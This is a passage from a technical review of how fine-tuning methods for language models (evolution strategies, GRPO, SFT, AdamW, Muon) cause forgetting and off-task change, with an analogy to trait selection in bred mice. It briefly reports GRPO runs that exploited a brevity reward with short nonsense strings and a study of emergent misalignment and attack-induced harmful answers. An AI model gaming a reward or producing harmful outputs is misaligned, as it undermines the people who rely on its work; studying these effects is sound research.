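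This suggests that much of the general ability lost under ES came from random drift and had little to do with the skills being learned. But drift is unlikely to explain why chemistry improved before the chemistry stage, since random changes rarely make a model better. The off-task divergence in the side-effect ratio includes both the drift and this transfer to chemistry.

The drift did little harm to performance on the trained tasks. When Hoy and colleagues mixed the weights of the final ES and GRPO models in various proportions, accuracy stayed close to or above a straight line between the two models' scores, even though the models had moved in almost perpendicular directions during training.

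### Studies that reached different conclusions

Other researchers have disagreed about whether ES has large side effects. The table gives the main differences between their experiments.

| Study | Model and training | Copies and duration | Test for side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, short answers | 30 copies, 1,000 rounds | KL divergence on new prompts of the trained kind |
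| *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 200 Countdown puzzles | 30 copies, about 500 rounds | HellaSwag |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, four tasks with 200 prompts each | 30 copies, 100 rounds per task | KL divergence on the other tasks, MMLU, IFEval |
| Ba and colleagues | Four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, large sets of mathematics problems | 32 copies, one or two passes through the data | Four or five unrelated benchmarks |

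Qiu and colleagues found that ES reached rewards similar to GRPO's with less divergence from the base model. They rewarded a model for giving answers as short as the shortest correct one, and did four runs per setting. At a reward of about 0.92, ES had a divergence of 0.81 nats, while GRPO had 1.59 at a reward of 0.91. At rewards of about 0.88 to 0.89, the divergence was 0.27 nats for ES and 1.38 for GRPO. Without a sufficient penalty for moving away from the base model, GRPO sometimes produced models that exploited the reward by giving short strings of nonsense. The researchers left those runs out of the averages.

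But Qiu and colleagues measured divergence on prompts like those they had trained on, which is mostly the denominator of the side-effect ratio. A low value means that the model trained with ES learned to be brief without changing its answers to such prompts more than necessary. It doesn't measure how the model's chemistry or coding answers changed. In Hoy and colleagues' first stage, ES similarly produced lower on-task divergence than GRPO, but its off-task divergence was higher. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, despite the different conclusions about side effects.

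In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues trained on Countdown and tracked one older ability with HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a short text. With ES, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 rounds, but the HellaSwag score kept falling until it was about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. After 500 updates, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO.

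The drift formula may explain this. Between rounds 200 and 500, squared drift grows 2.5-fold, but there is almost nothing left for the signal to improve. The researchers acknowledge that they used only one test of older abilities and that a larger population would have made the updates less noisy.

**Retention.** Ba and colleagues found that ES had moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, yet had mostly preserved the models' other abilities. They trained three models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested them on five other benchmarks. They generated 32 answers to each question and calculated both the accuracy of a single answer and the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the 32. All changes in the table are in percentage points, with ES first and GRPO second:

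| Model | GSM8K, single answer | Other tests, single answer | Other tests, any of 32 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +2.9 / +7.8 | 0.0 / +0.7 | +0.8 / −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +3.9 / +7.0 | +1.4 / +2.3 | +2.2 / −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.8 / +0.5 | −0.5 / +0.9 | +0.2 / −1.6 |

ES preserved other abilities better than GRPO in all three models with 32 attempts, but GRPO did better in all three with a single attempt. Which optimizer seems to have worse side effects therefore depends on the measure. GRPO tends to concentrate a model's answers on fewer lines of reasoning, which can improve the typical answer while making rare correct answers rarer.

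Some losses do not show in the averages. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several texts, Qwen2.5-1.5B's single-answer accuracy fell from 27.6% to 24.9% with ES and to 25.0% with GRPO.

ES also learned much less than GRPO in these experiments. Its accuracy gains on GSM8K were roughly 40% to 55% of GRPO's for the two smaller models, and the largest model, which already scored 91.8% before training, lost accuracy under ES. These results show that ES can leave other abilities largely intact, but they don't show that it would do so after learning as much as GRPO did.

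Ba and colleagues argue that only a small share of the ES changes matter. In four models, they reset the smallest 62% to 79% of the changes to zero, and accuracy on the trained task changed by less than half a point. However, random drift also produces many small changes and fewer large ones. When the researchers kept the largest 22% of changes to Llama-3.2-3B, 69% of the squared distance remained, close to the figure of about 68% expected from a normal distribution. Most of the movement was therefore still there, and it could have been drift. Keeping a random 22% of the changes instead would test whether the large ones are special.

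### What could explain the conflict

The experiments differ most obviously in how far the weights had drifted. By the formula, a typical weight changes by α√(T/N). Ba and colleagues used a step size of 0.00025, a third of Hoy and colleagues', and made two passes through GSM8K, which took about 234 rounds. A typical weight would have drifted by about 0.0007, compared with 0.0014 in one of Hoy and colleagues' stages and 0.0027 over all four. Little forgetting would be unsurprising in the experiment with the least drift.

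In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, the typical weight should have drifted by at least 0.0029, further than in either of the other two experiments. They still reported a low divergence, but they did not test unrelated abilities. If they had tested their models on MMLU, they might have found losses like those Hoy and colleagues found.

Stopping time contributes to this difference, and the best time to stop depends on the task. Hoy and colleagues extended single-task ES training from 100 to 300 rounds, which triples the squared drift according to the formula. Accuracy rose by another 8.4 points on chemistry, but by only 3.5 on Countdown and 0.9 on reading comprehension. A fixed number of rounds would therefore make ES look much more wasteful on reading comprehension than on chemistry.

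Ba and colleagues suggest that the forgetting Abdi and colleagues found came instead from overfitting to the 200 training puzzles. The small training set may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because training with GRPO on the same number of puzzles didn't reduce HellaSwag accuracy. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 Countdown puzzles, and after 100 rounds of ES their larger model had lost only half a point on MMLU, the same as with GRPO. To separate the two explanations, researchers could vary the number of training examples while keeping the rounds, step size and population the same.

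Model size and the choice of test could matter too. Abdi and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion weights, and drift might be more likely to harm a smaller model. But Ba and colleagues found little average loss in a model of the same size. They didn't use HellaSwag, so their tests may have missed the abilities most sensitive to drift.

The studies also differ in the quality of their GRPO runs. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, GRPO reached at most 14.8% in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, where ES scored 37.3%, and 56.4% in Abdi and colleagues', where ES scored 53.0%. So the optimizers ranked in opposite orders even on the target task. The studies also used different penalties for moving away from the base model, which should reduce GRPO's side effects. Hoy and colleagues trained without a penalty, Ba and colleagues used a small one, and Qiu and colleagues tried several strengths.

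### Population size

Population size can't explain the disagreement, because all four studies used 30 or 32 copies. It could still strongly affect any comparison. According to the drift formula, using 300 copies instead of 30 would reduce the squared drift to a tenth but require ten times the computation per round.

The simplest version of the theory also describes the trade-off between drift and computation. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way and the signal is clear, progress along it is P = αT. Substituting α = P/T into the drift formula gives

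squared drift = P²d/(NT)

For a given amount of progress, the drift then depends only on NT, the total number of copies that ES has tested. Doubling the population has the same effect as halving the step size and training for twice as many rounds. A developer could therefore reduce the side effects of ES by using more computation. If Hoy and colleagues had given ES no more computation than GRPO, they would have run about 27 rounds per task instead of 100. At the same step size, this would have reduced both the drift and the learning.

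Ba and colleagues tested how small a population can be before learning suffers. In a model with 0.5 billion weights, the reward fell with eight copies and rose with 64. In a model with 3 billion, 16 copies did almost as well as 64, with final rewards of 0.900 and 0.903. They conclude that larger models need fewer copies. But this experiment measured only the training reward. The squared drift should be four times as large with 16 copies as with 64, so a developer who chose the smallest population that still learned well might choose the one with the worst side effects.

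### Small networks and later hybrids

Later evidence from robot control and simple games is more favourable to ES. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) compared ES with several gradient-based reinforcement learning methods on sequences of changing tasks. They scored each method by how well it learned the tasks minus how much of that performance it later lost. ES scored significantly better than every gradient-based method in 8 of 18 settings, and no gradient-based method beat the evolutionary methods in any setting.

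Nisioti and colleagues attribute this to the way ES tests altered copies of a network. An update favours weights that still work after small random changes, so the network can often move towards a solution to the next task without losing the previous one. In their tests, ES solutions tolerated larger random changes than solutions from the other methods did.

These results may not carry over to language models, where Nisioti and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. Their networks had from a few hundred to a little over a million weights. Since drift relative to progress grows with √(d/N), it should be far larger for a model with billions of weights (d) and only 30 copies (N).

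However, ES can cause forgetting even without much drift. In *Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks*, Pitzalis, Nisioti and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to control three simulated bodies in succession, using hundreds of copies per round. With so few weights and so many copies, the random movement should have been slight. Performance on the first body still dropped sharply once training moved on, because the later tasks required different weights. Using some of the evaluations on earlier tasks greatly reduced the forgetting, but using too many made the later tasks harder to learn. Gradient descent causes the same kind of forgetting, so a difference in off-task change between ES and GRPO can't be attributed entirely to drift.

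A hybrid method might help separate the two causes. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes one that uses randomly altered copies of a model to generate varied answers, but updates the model with a gradient step that favours the better answers. It explores as ES does but doesn't add the averaged noise to the weights. If researchers trained one model with this method and another with plain ES to the same accuracy, and only the plain ES model got worse on unrelated tests, the averaged noise would be the likely cause.

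## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

ES and GRPO both learn from rewards but change the weights by different rules. In the language-model experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues, SFT and reinforcement learning (RL) used the same rule, AdamW, a common form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. The main difference was that SFT trained on answers from other models, while RL trained on the model's own answers and rewarded the correct ones. The results therefore help show whether side effects come from the optimizer or from the solution that the training data leads to.

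### Frontiers for SFT and RL

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 generated the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o generated the chemistry answers. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and a programming test.

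The researchers trained dozens of models each with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using different settings, and plotted accuracy on the new task against accuracy on the old ones. To draw each method's frontier, they fitted a curve through the models within two points of the best trade-off.

As the new skill improved, the old scores hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, and in mathematics even a small gain under SFT came with a considerable drop. In chemistry and tool use, SFT preserved some of the old abilities at first but lost them quickly as it approached high accuracy, so a single side-effect ratio for SFT would depend heavily on when training stopped. More careful tuning of RL can't explain the result, because the listed settings allow 80 combinations for SFT and only 10 for RL. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed the same trade-off under SFT in chemistry.

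### Predicting forgetting from the new task

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. The best predictor was the average KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned models, KL(base ‖ fine-tuned), on the new task's prompts. Computing it doesn't require testing the old abilities.

Most of the evidence comes from a small image classifier that first learned some handwritten digits and items of clothing. The researchers then trained it to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how well it still recognised clothing. The network answers with a digit. Any even digit counts as correct for an image of an even number, so many different solutions are equally accurate, as with written answers to a question.

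With about 500 runs per method, they fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting for each candidate measurement. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, base model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, trained model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation (another distance between distributions) | 0.80 |
| Change in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52–0.55 |
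| Change in weights (three measures) | 0.34–0.58 |

In the language models, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy.

Hoy, Wang and Pan used on-task KL divergence as the denominator of the side-effect ratio. If on-task divergence fully determined forgetting, any two optimizers with the same on-task divergence would have the same ratio of forgetting to divergence. They could still differ, as SFT and RL do, in how much divergence they needed to reach a given accuracy. Dividing forgetting by on-task divergence could hide that difference, whereas dividing it by the gain in accuracy would show it.

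### Changing the labels instead of the method

Shenfeld and colleagues ran two further experiments with the image classifier to test whether RL itself protects old abilities. In one, they trained with SFT but chose the labels that required the least change to the network.

Suppose the base model, given an image of a 4, assigns probability 0.40 to "4", 0.08 to "8", 0.02 to "0" and 0.50 in total to the odd digits. The closest distribution that is always correct drops the odd digits and keeps the proportions among the even ones, giving 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04. Its KL divergence from the base model, with the new distribution first, is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. One of the ordinary SFT runs instead used the label "0" for every even digit. A model that learned this perfectly would be just as accurate, but its divergence would be ln(1/0.02) ≈ 3.9 nats.

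SFT on the closest labels forgot less than RL did, so SFT does not inevitably forget more. In the other experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train a network on the outputs of an RL-trained one. The SFT network matched the RL network's accuracy on both the new task and the old one. They conclude that how much a model forgets depends on the distribution it learns, not on how it got there.

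These are strong controls because they change the training labels but not the method. However, they were run on a network with only ten possible outputs. For a mathematics problem, nobody can list every correct answer and calculate the closest distribution over them.

### Why a model's own answers lead to nearby solutions

RL can approach the closest solution without calculating it. If the base model in the example classified the image many times and we discarded the wrong answers, 80% of the rest would be "4", 16% "8" and 4% "0", which is the closest correct distribution. Filtering the model's own samples preserves the proportions among correct answers, whereas an outside source may favor an answer that the model would rarely give.

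An RL step moves the model part of the way towards its own filtered answers, then samples again from the updated model. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, repeating this leads to

π† = the always-correct model π with the smallest KL(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the base model. The proof requires rewards of 0 or 1 and a family of models with a convenient mathematical shape, which neural networks generally lack. It therefore explains a tendency and does not guarantee the result for a language model.

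RL also differs from SFT by learning from wrong answers, which it makes less probable. To find out which difference matters, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task. A simplified RL method that trained only on the model's own correct answers had a trade-off similar to GRPO's. SimPO, which learns from both correct and incorrect answers written by other models, behaved like SFT. The protection therefore came from using the model's own answers.

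### Where the KL rule is weaker

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) agree in *Retaining by Doing* that RL forgets less, mainly because of where its training answers come from. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on instruction following, MMLU questions or Countdown puzzles, then tested them on the other two tasks as well as mathematics and safety. On Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B gained 60.4 points with GRPO and improved slightly on the other tests. With SFT on a larger Llama model's answers, it gained 25.5 points and lost an average of 36.4 points on the other tests.

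However, they found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 between on-task KL divergence and forgetting. A straight line would account for about 27% of the variation (0.52²), compared with 71% for Shenfeld and colleagues' curve. The table gives their figures for the two smallest models. "Self-SFT" means training on correct answers the base model produced before training began. Each cell gives the KL divergence, followed by the average drop in performance on other tasks in percentage points.

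| Model and training task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

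GRPO had the lowest divergence and the least forgetting in every row. But in four of the six rows, the SFT method with the larger divergence caused less forgetting than the other SFT method. For Qwen on MMLU, ordinary SFT had three times the divergence of Self-SFT but lost two fewer points.

The correlation is also low partly because it pools three tasks with very different scales. The divergences on Countdown are in the hundreds, probably because they add up over long answers, although average forgetting there is only slightly greater than on MMLU (16.5 points compared with 15.0). When calculated for each task from the same figures, the correlation is about 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the other two. Each of these correlations is based on only six data points and mostly reflects the gap between GRPO and the SFT methods. On-task KL divergence therefore seems to predict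 well whether RL or SFT will cause more forgetting on a given task, but poorly which of two SFT runs will.

Self-SFT, which trains the base model on its own correct answers, raises a second problem. These answers are samples from the closest correct distribution, which protected old abilities well in the image task. Yet the Self-SFT models forgot heavily, and their large divergences show that they did not stay close to the base model. A likely reason is that only five answers were sampled per prompt and the models trained on the correct ones twice, so they could learn those particular wordings instead of the full range of answers the base model might have given. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the models then failed to reach the same accuracy, even with more training.

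When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT matched or exceeded its usual accuracy with little or no forgetting. They also repeated Shenfeld and colleagues' second control in language models by applying SFT to answers collected during a GRPO run. The resulting models learned slightly less and forgot slightly more than models trained with GRPO. The training data thus explains most of the gap between SFT and RL in language models too, but only if it is updated as the model changes.

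RL's advantage may also depend on the task. Chen and colleagues simulated old and new knowledge as two humps in a probability distribution. RL preserved the old hump well when the model already had a second hump fairly near the new target. When that target was further away, RL began to forget too. RL should therefore cause fewer side effects when the model can almost do the new task already than when the task is entirely new to it.

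### Testing the rule on evolution strategies

The SFT and RL runs in these studies use the same weight-update rule, so the studies can't show whether the KL rule holds for an optimizer that adds random drift. Hoy and colleagues' experiments partly test this. After the first task, Countdown, ES had a lower median on-task divergence than GRPO (0.200 vs. 0.381 nats). But its off-task divergence was about three times as high as GRPO's (0.11 vs. 0.04), when it should have been lower if on-task divergence determined all side effects.

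This refutes a broad version of the rule, that on-task divergence predicts how much a model's other answers change under any optimizer. Drift could explain the result, because it can change answers about chemistry without affecting answers on Countdown.

Shenfeld and colleagues predicted lost accuracy, not off-task divergence, so this result does not refute their claim. Accuracy had hardly fallen at that stage. MMLU scores were down half a point with either method. Average accuracy on the three untrained tasks had risen by 1.3 points with ES and fallen by 0.3 with GRPO, and both changes are small enough to be chance. The two studies also put different models first in the KL formula, though this mattered little in the image task.

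After training on all four tasks, ES did worse than GRPO on MMLU. It also diverged more from the original model on those tasks, by an average of about 0.85 nats compared with 0.50 for GRPO. This fits the original rule, but the chemistry task dominates both averages, and its divergence varied enormously between runs.

A better test would apply the SFT control to ES. Researchers could use SFT to train a fresh copy of the base model on an ES-trained model's answers to the training task, until the two models' answers on that task matched. If the copy lost as much general ability as the ES model, the cause would be the solution that ES found. If it lost much less, the cause would be the drift in the ES model's weights, which the copy would not have.

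### AdamW, SGD and Muon

Researchers can also keep the training answers fixed and change only the rule for updating the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. If two weights consistently have gradients of 10 and 0.1, SGD moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second. AdamW divides each step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so the two weights move about equally far. Muon, a newer optimizer, updates each weight matrix as a whole and evens out the update across its main directions.

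*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on whether this choice affects forgetting. Liu, Wang and Zhang trained one copy of GPT-2 small from scratch with AdamW and another with Muon. They then fine-tuned both on mathematics, instruction following and programming, using a range of learning rates and saving models along the way. This gave a frontier for each optimizer of loss on the new task against loss on the original training text.

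In every case, the optimizer used to pretrain the base model also gave the best frontier between learning and forgetting. AdamW and Muon each caused the least forgetting in the model pretrained with that optimizer. Models trained with SGD could learn the new tasks reasonably well, but forgot significantly more at the same level of learning. AdamW also gave the best frontier on Llama-2-7B, another model pretrained with AdamW.

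To explain this, Liu and colleagues approximate forgetting for a small weight change Δθ as

forgetting ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

H describes how sharply the loss on the original text curves upwards in each direction around the base model. Two updates of the same length can therefore cause very different amounts of forgetting, depending on their direction. Models trained with AdamW and Muon have different patterns of internal activity, so their H differs too. Under simplifying assumptions, further training with the optimizer that produced the base model tends to move it in directions that cause less forgetting.

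Their results also show why frontiers matter when comparing full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. For every LoRA model, the researchers could find a fully fine-tuned model, often trained at a lower learning rate, that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Comparing only the learning rates at which each method learned best would have hidden this, because LoRA generally forgot less at those rates, as its reputation suggests.

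*Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) compares optimizers at a single matched fine-tuning loss. Muon-based methods caused about 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW on one small model and 2.1 times as much on another. Both base models had been trained with AdamW, so the gap may come from switching optimizers rather than from a fault in Muon.

Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, tested all four combinations on models with 1.2 billion weights. The table gives the rise in loss on the original kind of text after SFT at one learning rate:

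| Base model trained with | SFT with AdamW | SFT with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Muon | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Switching from AdamW in pretraining to Muon in fine-tuning increased forgetting by about half, but the reverse switch did no harm. The choice of optimizer in pretraining mattered at least as much as the choice in fine-tuning. However, the runs were not matched on what the models learned. The AdamW base model also scored higher on six benchmarks after SFT with Muon (17.2% compared with 15.8%), so some of the extra forgetting may have accompanied extra learning.

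The amount of pretraining can also matter. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) treats forgetting as a property of the base model and links the gap between Muon and AdamW to how well that model withstands changes to its weights.

With RL, the choice between AdamW and Muon made little difference. Zhao and colleagues ran GRPO with both on four base models, tuning each optimizer's learning rate. On Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on a mathematics test was 77.8% with AdamW and 78.2% with Muon. Muon moved the weight matrices 3.6 times as far on average, but the optimizers' effects on six unrelated benchmarks differed by less than 0.7 points on all four base models. On each model, the optimizer with the lower on-task KL divergence better preserved performance on those benchmarks. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' rule, but all four models would agree with it by chance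 one time in 16, and two other measures of forgetting did not consistently follow KL divergence on the Qwen models.

Given these results, part of GRPO's advantage over ES could come from using the same optimizer that produced the model. Hoy and colleagues ran GRPO with AdamW on a Qwen3 model, and Zhao and colleagues report that the Qwen3 models were also trained with AdamW. This part is probably small, since changing the optimizer within GRPO made so little difference. Repeating the experiment on a base model pretrained with Muon would test this.

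## Off-target change under natural and artificial selection

Selecting for one trait in a population also changes other traits. Researchers have been breeding mice for long-distance running on an exercise wheel since the 1990s. *Selective Breeding for Voluntary Wheel-Running Behavior in Mice* (Whitehead, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the selected mice run about three times as far per day as unselected ones. The selected mice are also smaller and leaner, and they have larger hearts. Biologists call a change in an unselected trait a correlated response, and they can often predict it before selection begins.

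Selection changes the next generation only if the population has heritable variation, meaning differences that offspring inherit from their parents. For a single trait, the breeder's equation gives the expected response:

R = h²S

S is the selected parents' average minus the whole population's average. R is the change in the next generation's average, and h² is the heritability, the share of the trait's variance due to the additive effects of inherited genes. If the average mouse runs 5 km a day, the selected parents average 7 km, and the heritability is 0.25, their offspring should average 5.5 km.

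Correlated responses occur largely because one gene can affect several traits. If some gene variants both increase running and reduce body size, breeding from the best runners will also produce smaller mice.

### Lande's equation

The Lande equation extends the breeder's equation to several traits:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Δz̄ lists the change in each trait's mean over one generation. The selection gradient β lists how much an individual's relative fitness rises with each trait when the other traits stay the same. The genetic covariance matrix G has the heritable variance of each trait on its diagonal and the genetic covariances between traits elsewhere. A positive covariance means that individuals who inherit a high value of one trait tend to inherit a high value of the other.

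*Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* splits the response of each trait i into two parts:

direct response = Gᵢᵢβᵢ

indirect response = Σ Gᵢⱼβⱼ, summed over all other traits j

Suppose two traits each have a variance of 1, their covariance is 0.5, and selection acts on the first trait only, with a strength of 1. Then

change in trait 1 = 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

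change in trait 2 = 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.5

The second trait changes half as much as the first, so the side-effect ratio is 0.5. Selecting twice as strongly would double both changes and leave the ratio the same. When selection acts on trait 1 alone, the ratio is always G₁₂/G₁₁, which depends on the population's existing variation.

### Evolvability and respondability

Selection often acts on several traits at once, so biologists need a measure that works for any direction of selection. Hansen and Houle proposed two in 2008, which Watanabe (2023), in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*, writes as

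evolvability e = βᵀGβ / βᵀβ

respondability r = |Gβ| / |β|

Evolvability (e) is the response in the direction of selection, and respondability (r) is the length of the whole response, both per unit of selection. The ratio e/r is the cosine of the angle between selection and response. It is 1 if the population moves exactly in the direction of selection and approaches 0 if nearly all the movement is perpendicular to it.

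In the example, e is 1 and r is √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12, so the cosine is about 0.89 and the angle is about 27°. The side-effect ratio of 0.5 is the tangent of this angle. With the same G, if selection favoured both traits equally, each would change by 1.5 and the angle would be zero. The ratio therefore depends on which traits are the target as well as on G.

Populations differ in how closely their response follows the direction of selection. *The macroevolutionary consequences of phenotypic integration* describes simulations that applied 1,000 random directions of selection to each of 97 matrices of trait correlations. The response tended to turn further away from the direction of selection when the traits were more tightly correlated.

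The angle leaves out the size of the response, a weakness that *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution* points out in a study of red deer. If every entry of G in the example were a hundred times smaller, the angle would still be 27°, but the population would hardly respond. Biologists therefore report evolvability as well.

Watanabe also describes conditional evolvability, the response that remains when selection prevents all the other traits from changing. In the example, keeping trait 2 constant requires selection on it with a strength of −0.5. Trait 1 then changes by 1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.75, so removing the side effect reduces progress on the target by a quarter. A developer who penalises changes to a model's other answers may face a similar trade-off.

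### How units change the ratio

Suppose both traits in the example are lengths in centimetres. If a researcher measures the second trait in millimetres instead, its change becomes 5. The side-effect ratio then rises from 0.5 to 5, and the angle between selection and response from 27° to 79°, even though the animals are the same.

Biologists can remove the units in more than one way. Dividing each change by the trait's heritable standard deviation, which is 1 cm for both traits here, gives a ratio of 0.5 again. *Genetic constraints predict evolutionary divergence in Dalechampia blossoms* instead expresses change as a percentage of the trait's mean. If the means are 20 cm and 5 cm, the first trait has changed by 5% and the second by 10%, so the ratio is 2. *Two common, often coexisting grassland plant species differ in their evolutionary potential* keeps the original units, such as grams of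 plant matter and days until flowering. This makes each response easy to interpret, but a ratio of grams to days has no natural scale.

### The same structure in a gradient step

Gradient descent has a counterpart to Lande's equation. Let f(x) be one number that a model produces for input x, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. Training on x moves the weights along the gradient ∇f(x), which lists how much f(x) would change with each weight. For a small step, the effect on another input x′ is

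change in f(x′) ≈ η · g · k(x′, x)

k(x′, x) = ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)

Here η is the step size and g is how strongly the loss pushes f(x) up or down. The function k is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much the two inputs' gradients overlap. It is a simpler version of the term K in Ren's formula for the effect of one training example on another. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) arranges these overlaps in a matrix for different problems and answers. If all the off-diagonal entries were zero, training on one problem would not affect any other, but they rarely are in language models.

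The side-effect ratio depends on which input the model is trained on, even though the overlap between two inputs is the same in both directions. Suppose a model has only two weights and the gradients are (2, 1) for x and (1, 1) for x′. Their overlap is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, and the overlap of x with itself is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. Training on x therefore moves the answer to x′ by 3/5 = 0.6 times as much as the answer to x. The overlap of x′ with itself is only 2, so training on x′ moves the answer to x by 3/2 = 1.5 times as much as the answer to x′.

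The two formulas correspond as follows:

| | Selection on one trait | Gradient step on one input |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Mean of each trait | Output for each input |
| Existing structure | Genetic covariances G | Gradient overlaps k |
| Off-target change / target change | G₁₂ / G₁₁ | k(x′, x) / k(x, x) |

The step size cancels out of the ratio just as the strength of selection does. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, goes further and writes selection and most learning algorithms in one form:

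Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f pushes towards better performance, and the matrix M determines how far the system moves when pushed in each direction. The term b covers influences such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. Under natural selection, M is the covariance matrix of the traits. Plain gradient descent and AdamW use different matrices M, so they can follow the same gradient but have different side-effect ratios. Frank presents the equation as a way of dividing up change, not as an empirical hypothesis, so we can't use it to determine which optimizer has larger side effects.

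### Does gradient overlap predict side effects?

The kernel formula is exact only for very small steps, and it becomes less reliable the more training changes the model. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022), Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested it on 14 language tasks and found that it often described fine-tuning well when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues proved a limit on the error of this kind of approximation when training includes a penalty for moving away from the base model's weights. But a strong penalty can stop the model from learning the task well.

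In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used gradient overlap to study the emergent misalignment that can follow training on insecure code. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 similar secure ones with the gradients of a misaligned model's harmful answers. When one insecure and one secure example were picked at random, the insecure one overlapped more with the harmful answers 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, compared with 50% expected by chance.

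These figures come from models already trained on insecure code, so the training may have created some of the overlap. A biologist who measured G only after selection would have the same problem.

In a second experiment, Reddy and colleagues measured overlap before training. They used a small Qwen model to find the 20% of examples in Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples, whose gradients were most like those of unsafe answers. They then fine-tuned three other models on the remaining examples. One kind of attack made the Qwen3-1.7B model give harmful answers 37% of the time, compared with 47.7% after training on the full dataset. When a language model chose which 20% to remove by reading the text, the attack still succeeded 47.3% of the time. The gradient method also gave the lowest rates for the Llama and Olmo models. Gradient overlap can evidently help predict a side effect that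 is hard to see in the training text, although this experiment did not test how accurately it predicts the effect's size.

### Separating drift from correlated responses

Lande's equation gives the average response, but the traits of a finite population also drift. Some parents leave more offspring than others by chance, and their traits become more common whether or not anyone selected them. *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* simulates drift as a random change with covariance G/Nₑ in each generation, where Nₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would drift at the same rate.

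*Can a Hybrid Line Break a Selection Limit on Behavioral Evolution* gives an effective population size of about 35 for each line of the wheel-running mice. A line is a group that breeds only within itself. If G stayed constant, a line's mean for any trait would typically drift by √(10/35) ≈ 0.53 heritable standard deviations in ten generations. A difference between one selected line and one unselected line could therefore easily be due to drift.

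The mouse experiment deals with this by using several selected lines and several control lines. *Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice* describes how the researchers bought 224 mice in 1993, mated them at random for two generations and divided their descendants into eight lines. They picked four lines at random for selection and kept the other four as controls. In each generation, they measure how far the young mice run on their fifth and sixth days with a wheel. In the selected lines, they breed from the male and the female that ran farthest in each of ten families. In the control lines, they choose a male and a female from each family without regard to running. They never mate siblings.

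A correlated response should appear in all the selected lines, whereas drift should change each line independently. Whitehead and colleagues therefore compare the difference between selected and control lines with the differences among lines within each group. The test's degrees of freedom depend on the number of lines, so eight lines in two groups give only six, however many mice the researchers measure.

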